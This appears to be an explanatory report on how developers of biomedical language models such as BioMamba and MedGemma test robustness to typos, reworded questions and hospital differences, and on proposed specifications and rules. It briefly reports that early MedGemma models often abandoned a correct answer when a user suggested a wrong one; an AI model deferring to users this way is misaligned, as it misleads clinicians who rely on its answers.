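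A difference between a model's scores on two datasets is hard to interpret. The model may do worse on the second dataset because its questions are harder, as with MedGemma on MedXpertQA. Differences between the datasets can also cancel out, for example if the second has unfamiliar abbreviations but easier questions.

Data from another hospital are more informative, but without pairs of original and altered items they still do not show what caused an error.

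### What release papers report

The table lists the main test sets that developers used when they presented nine specialised models.

| Model | Year | Main test sets |
|---|---|---|
| BioBERT | 2019 | NCBI-Disease, BC5CDR and other sets for named entity recognition; relations between genes, drugs and diseases; BioASQ questions |
| SciBERT | 2019 | NCBI-Disease, BC5CDR and sets drawn from computer science papers |
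| PubMedBERT | 2020 | BLURB, a collection of 13 biomedical datasets |
| BioGPT | 2022 | PubMedQA, relations between drugs and diseases, classification of cancer abstracts |
| Med-PaLM 2 | 2023 | MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA, medical parts of MMLU, new "adversarial" questions |
| Meditron | 2023 | MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA, medical parts of MMLU |
| MedGemma | 2025 | MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA, medical parts of MMLU, AfriMed-QA, AgentClinic, medical images |
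| MedGemma 1.5 | 2026 | MedQA, questions about patient records, medical images |
| BioMamba | 2026 | BioASQ, PubMedQA, hospital discharge notes, six general test sets |

None of these sets is a perturbed copy of another. Med-PaLM 2 comes closest in name, but its "adversarial" questions have no unaltered versions.

The 2019 papers came out before most of the biomedical tests described above, so their developers had few existing test sets to use. That excuse was weaker by 2023 and hardly applies to a model released in October 2026.

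In *BioMamba*, Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2026) presented a family of five such models with between 130 million and 2.7 billion parameters. They started from Mamba2, a general model whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, rather than with the square of the length as in most language models. They trained it further on a mixture of 80% PubMed abstracts, 10% web text and 10% Wikipedia.

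BioMamba's developers were careful in many ways when they evaluated their models. They compared each model with the Mamba2 model it came from, splitting text into fragments the same way for both. They repeated the question-answering experiments with three random starting points and reported confidence intervals. They also fine-tuned Mamba2 with BioMamba's training schedule to check that the schedule did not explain BioMamba's advantage.

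After fine-tuning, the largest BioMamba answered 74 of 82 BioASQ questions correctly, the same number as Mamba2. On 200 yes-or-no questions from PubMedQA, it got 146 right and Mamba2 got 141. The models also wrote sections of discharge notes, and researchers used two inference models to check these for contradictions with the patient's admission information. Between 7.0% and 9.4% of the sections contained contradictions, depending on the model and the amount of randomness allowed in its word choice.

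These checks vary the training run, the fine-tuning schedule and the randomness of the output, but not the wording of the question or note. Yue and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they did not assess robustness to distribution shift, a change in the kind of data a model receives. A team can therefore do rigorous work on ordinary benchmarks without assessing robustness.

Google has published more about MedGemma than most developers do about their models. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues), a version of the MedGemma work published in *Nature Medicine* in October 2026, reports results on tasks held out of training. MedGemma beat the general Gemma 3 models by 2.6% to 10% on questions about medical images and by 15.5% to 18.1% at classifying findings in chest X-rays. These tasks test whether a skill carries over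 to other data, but not whether a small change to an input would alter the answer.

The original MedGemma card, in a copy hosted by AlphaNeural, compares the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma with the general model it came from. MedGemma scored higher on every text-only health benchmark, including 64.4% against 50.7% on MedQA. However, it scored lower on questions about synthetic patient records, with 67.6% against 70.9%.

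Google could have repeated the same comparison on altered questions. Cocchieri and colleagues did, and the general model was right more often on all seven forms of a question.

The card also describes internal red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model break its developer's content policies. This tests safety rather than robustness, so a model could pass and still fail to recognize a drug because of a typo.

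Google's *MedGemma 1.5 model card* warns that the model may be more sensitive than Gemma 3 to the exact prompt, and that Google has neither evaluated nor optimised it for conversations with several turns. The second warning is consistent with what Manczak and colleagues found with the first MedGemma models, which often changed a right answer when a user suggested a wrong one. Such warnings are useful, but a user choosing between two models would also need to know how much the wording of a prompt affects each one, which scores on a set of reworded questions would show.

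Google announced MedGemma 2 on 3 December 2026. *Introducing MedGemma 2* (Mohta and Golden, 2026) presents it as a model for building clinical tools that run on servers or offline devices. According to Redacción Médica's *MedGemma 2* (2026), it can consult patient records, calculate clinical scores and cite the guidelines it relies on. The small version scores 82.3% on MedQA, up from 69.1% for its predecessor.

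That is a large gain on the original questions, but it does not show whether the new model would still choose tuberculosis when chlamydia is removed from the options. The new functions also need their own tests. A model that looks up a patient's record has to recognise a misspelled drug name in it, and one that cites guidelines has to avoid being misled by false text that looks like a guideline, which was the most damaging kind of misinformation in MedMisBench.

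### Why the tests are missing

Part of the explanation is that the standard collections of biomedical test sets contain only unaltered items, so developers who run them don't test their models on altered ones. Peng and colleagues created BLUE, which has ten datasets covering five tasks, and Gu and colleagues created BLURB, which has thirteen covering six. Both are modeled on GLUE, a general benchmark. GLUE gained an altered counterpart, AdvGLUE, in 2021, but BLUE and BLURB have no equivalent.

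Adding altered versions to these two collections would not reach many developers, though. Ho and colleagues found that only four of the 117 models had been evaluated on BLUE and four on BLURB. BioELECTRA was evaluated on both, so the total is seven models, or 6%. Ho and colleagues suggest that researchers may have lost interest because scores on many of the datasets are already high.

High scores on a benchmark are a good reason to test models on altered versions of it, which can reveal differences that the original no longer shows. AdvGLUE, for example, revealed a difference between ELECTRA and DeBERTa.

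Developers use individual datasets more often than either collection. They evaluated 27 models on NCBI-Disease, 21 on the diseases in BC5CDR, 18 on MedNLI and 10 on PubMedQA. Outside researchers have made perturbed versions of all four. The lack of a perturbed BLURB therefore explains why these tests are not routine, but it does not explain why so few developers use the existing methods.

Cost is another common explanation, but how far it applies depends on the kind of test. A simple fixed test set requires negligible extra computing. BioMamba's two biomedical question sets, for example, contain 282 questions in total. A program could put a typo into each one in seconds, and the model would then give 282 more short answers. By comparison, each BioMamba model processed about 1.6 billion word fragments in three passes through its training text.

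Medical test sets are expensive to build because experts have to check them. Physicians repeatedly reviewed the brand-name questions in RABBITS, for example. Once a set has been checked, any later developer can use it without paying for another review. Model-guided attacks cost more to repeat because the search has to query each new model many times. Cost can therefore explain why few developers build new medical test sets or run elaborate attacks, but it is a poor reason to skip a typo test.

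Developers also have a commercial or academic reason to avoid these tests. If one team reports that its model falls from 85% to 60% on altered questions and a competitor reports only 85%, the more open team looks worse. Neither survey measured this motive, but it would help explain why so few developers run even the tests that need few resources. A shared requirement would remove the disadvantage, because every team would have to publish the same kinds of figures.

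Some developers may reasonably prefer to leave adversarial testing to outsiders, who have no stake in the result and can test many models in the same way. Outsiders also tend to find problems that a developer did not think to look for. Most of the results on altered medical questions come from researchers who did not build the models they tested.

But they can start only once they have access to a model, and by then fewer people can fix what they find. Xian and colleagues set out who can respond to a robustness test, and how costly each response is:

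| What changes | Who can change it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The model's parameters | Developer | High |
| The model's design | Developer | High |
| The prompt | User | Low |
| How far the user trusts the model | User | Medium |

A developer who finds a weakness before release can choose a different training method, but a hospital that finds it later can usually change only the prompt or how staff use the answers. In the medical tests, prompts that warned models about irrelevant or false information did little to help.

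Outside testing is also likely to be uneven, because researchers have strong reasons to test a widely used model from Google but fewer to test all five sizes of a small academic model. The small model may go untested if its developers do not test it themselves.

### Specifications for particular tasks

Xian and colleagues propose that developers write a "robustness specification" for each task, listing the changes that a model must withstand. Each entry should link a likely cause of trouble, such as a typo, to the aspect of performance that needs protection, such as the safety of a recommended dose.

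They contrast this with tests based on a simplified threat. In those, a program looks for harmful changes within a fixed distance of the original text:

d(x, x′) < ε

Here x is the original text, x′ is the altered text, and d is the edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. ε limits how large d can be. This limit makes it easier to state exactly what a test covers, but edit distance is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Changing "10 mg" to "100 mg" takes one edit and makes the dose ten times larger, while changing "acetaminophen" to "Tylenol" takes at least six edits and leaves the drug the same.

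A test based on priorities would start from changes that people expect to occur in practice. For a model that reads patient records, these might be misspellings and substituted drug names. Such a test would overlap with one based on edit distance, since many real typos are also within a small edit distance. Xian and colleagues favour tests based on priorities because they direct limited testing effort towards problems that users are likely to meet.

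The main example is a chatbot that helps people request non-prescription medicines. Its specification lists nine scenarios. The table gives seven of them, with invented examples of how a developer could turn each one into a test.

| Scenario in the specification | Possible test | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases and typos | Write "ibuprofin" instead of "ibuprofen" | The same advice as before |
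| Drug combinations and dosage limits | Change two 500 mg paracetamol tablets at once to four | Warn that the dose is too high |
| Interactions and patient history | Add that the user takes warfarin, a blood thinner, to a question about ibuprofen | Warn about bleeding |
| Partly missing information | Remove a child's age | Ask for it, or decline |
| Off-topic requests and non-existent drugs | Replace the drug with an invented name | Explain that it does not recognise the drug |
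| Limited authority to prescribe | Ask for a prescription drug | Refuse |
| Conversations of up to 12 turns | Suggest a wrong dose in the tenth turn | Keep the correct dose |

One of the other two scenarios covers specialised vocabulary, including the products of major drug companies, and the other covers stock availability and the provider's preferences. A brand-name test like RABBITS would fit the first.

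The list covers both oversensitivity and overstability, because a typo should not change the advice but a mention of warfarin or extra tablets should. The developer's specification does not cover a thirteenth turn, and it counts a refusal as correct in some cases.

The example is still too vague to enforce because it describes a chatbot that has been "extensively tested" under these scenarios without giving a number of questions or a pass mark. Xian and colleagues intend each entry to become a few quantitative tests. For typos, the chatbot might have to answer 300 representative questions without giving one dangerous answer. Buyers could use figures like these to compare two chatbots.

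A developer that writes its own list of test scenarios could leave out those in which its model does badly, so Xian and colleagues want researchers and others in the field to endorse specifications. Even a list written in good faith will miss problems that nobody foresaw. Adversarial searches are better at finding those problems, and developers could then add them to the next version of the list.

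The proposal suits a finished product better than a general-purpose medical model. MedGemma has no single task, and Google describes it as a starting point for developers building healthcare applications. Google cannot test for every pharmacy, clinic and hospital, but it could test the changes that matter in nearly all of them, such as typos, brand names and reworded questions, and leave the rest to each product's developer. Xian and colleagues suggest something similar for systems made of several models, where each part could have its own specification.

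### Robustness scores in pathology

In pathology, developers are starting to publish a common robustness score for specialised models that process microscope images of tissue. A well-known weakness of these models is that they can learn to recognise the hospital along with the disease, because hospitals use different stains, scanners and laboratory procedures.

*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) introduced a measure of this, the robustness index. It examines which images a model represents as similar. In simplified form:

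Robustness index = neighbours with the same tissue or cancer type / neighbours from the same hospital

Suppose that 30 of the 50 images closest to a given one show the same type of cancer as it does, and 40 of the 50 come from the same hospital. The index would be 30/40, or 0.75. A value above 1 means biology influences the model's representation more than the hospital does.

De Jong and colleagues tested ten publicly available models. Only one had an index above 1, and only slightly. The weakness also affected classifiers built on these models. When a classifier chose the wrong type of cancer, the error tended to come from confusing the image with others from the same hospital. Similarly, the paper classifier that Ming and colleagues tested used a paper's topic as a clue to its study design.

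The index became part of PathoROB, a public benchmark that covers 28 biological classes and images from 34 medical centres. In July 2026, *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* evaluated ten models on PathoROB that the researchers had fine-tuned for robustness, including their own model, AquaViT.

PathoROB compares real images from different hospitals rather than originals with altered copies, so it is not strictly a perturbed test set. Researchers can still estimate how strongly tissue type and hospital each affect the model, because they know both for every image. A text benchmark could use the same design, with notes from many hospitals about the same conditions.

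A common score may also rise faster than general robustness once developers train models to do well on it. Using several measures helps guard against this. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) proposes another measure and applies it to 20 models that process small sections of a slide. The models ranked in much the same order on three benchmarks, with a rank correlation of about 0.90 (1 would mean an identical order), which suggests that the rankings reflect more than the peculiarities of one dataset.

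Pathologists had the advantage of knowing one major source of error in advance. Medical text has many, from typos to false claims, and the results for one do not predict the results for another. A single robustness score for medical language models would hide these differences. A short table of results for a few kinds of alteration would be more useful, and developers could produce it from existing test sets.

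### What rules and checklists require

Xian and colleagues describe no rule that specifies which robustness tests developers should run on a medical language model. They find that the main legal frameworks recognise both natural changes in data and deliberate attacks, but lack the detail a developer would need to design a test.

As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure throughout their use, and it specifically mentions inputs designed to make a model err. Software that counts as a medical device is high-risk under the Act if an outside body has to assess it. However, the Act does not specify which altered inputs to test or how far a model's score may fall on them, so two developers could both claim to comply after running very different tests.

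In the United States, a rule called HTI-1 covers the software hospitals use to manage health records. As published in 2024, it requires developers of certified software to disclose information about the predictive tools they supply and to analyse risks, including risks to robustness. Xian and colleagues note that the rule focuses mainly on transparency and contains no detailed robustness requirements. They criticise the Federal AI Risk Management Act, a US bill, on similar grounds.

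Reporting checklists are meant to make published studies complete. Researchers who follow CONSORT-AI, a 2020 checklist for clinical trials of AI systems, explain how they handled poor-quality input data. They also report any analysis of the system's errors or explain why they left one out. The checklist does not require tests on altered inputs. Most release papers, including those for BioBERT and BioMamba, do not report clinical trials, so it would not apply to them. The same approach would still suit release papers, with developers either reporting results on altered inputs or explaining why they had none.

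Device rules also tend to apply to the finished product rather than the model inside it. Under MedGemma's licence, for example, anyone who wants to use the model directly for diagnosis or treatment must first get it approved as a medical device, according to The Decoder's *Google's MedGemma 1.5 brings 3D CT and MRI analysis*. Google accepts no liability, and users are solely responsible for how they use the output.

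Leaving this testing to the companies that build on MedGemma makes some sense, because they know who will use their products and what those users will ask. But it also means that each company has to discover the model's general weaknesses for itself. If ten companies build on MedGemma, all ten may run the same test of how it handles typos, or each may assume someone else has already run it.
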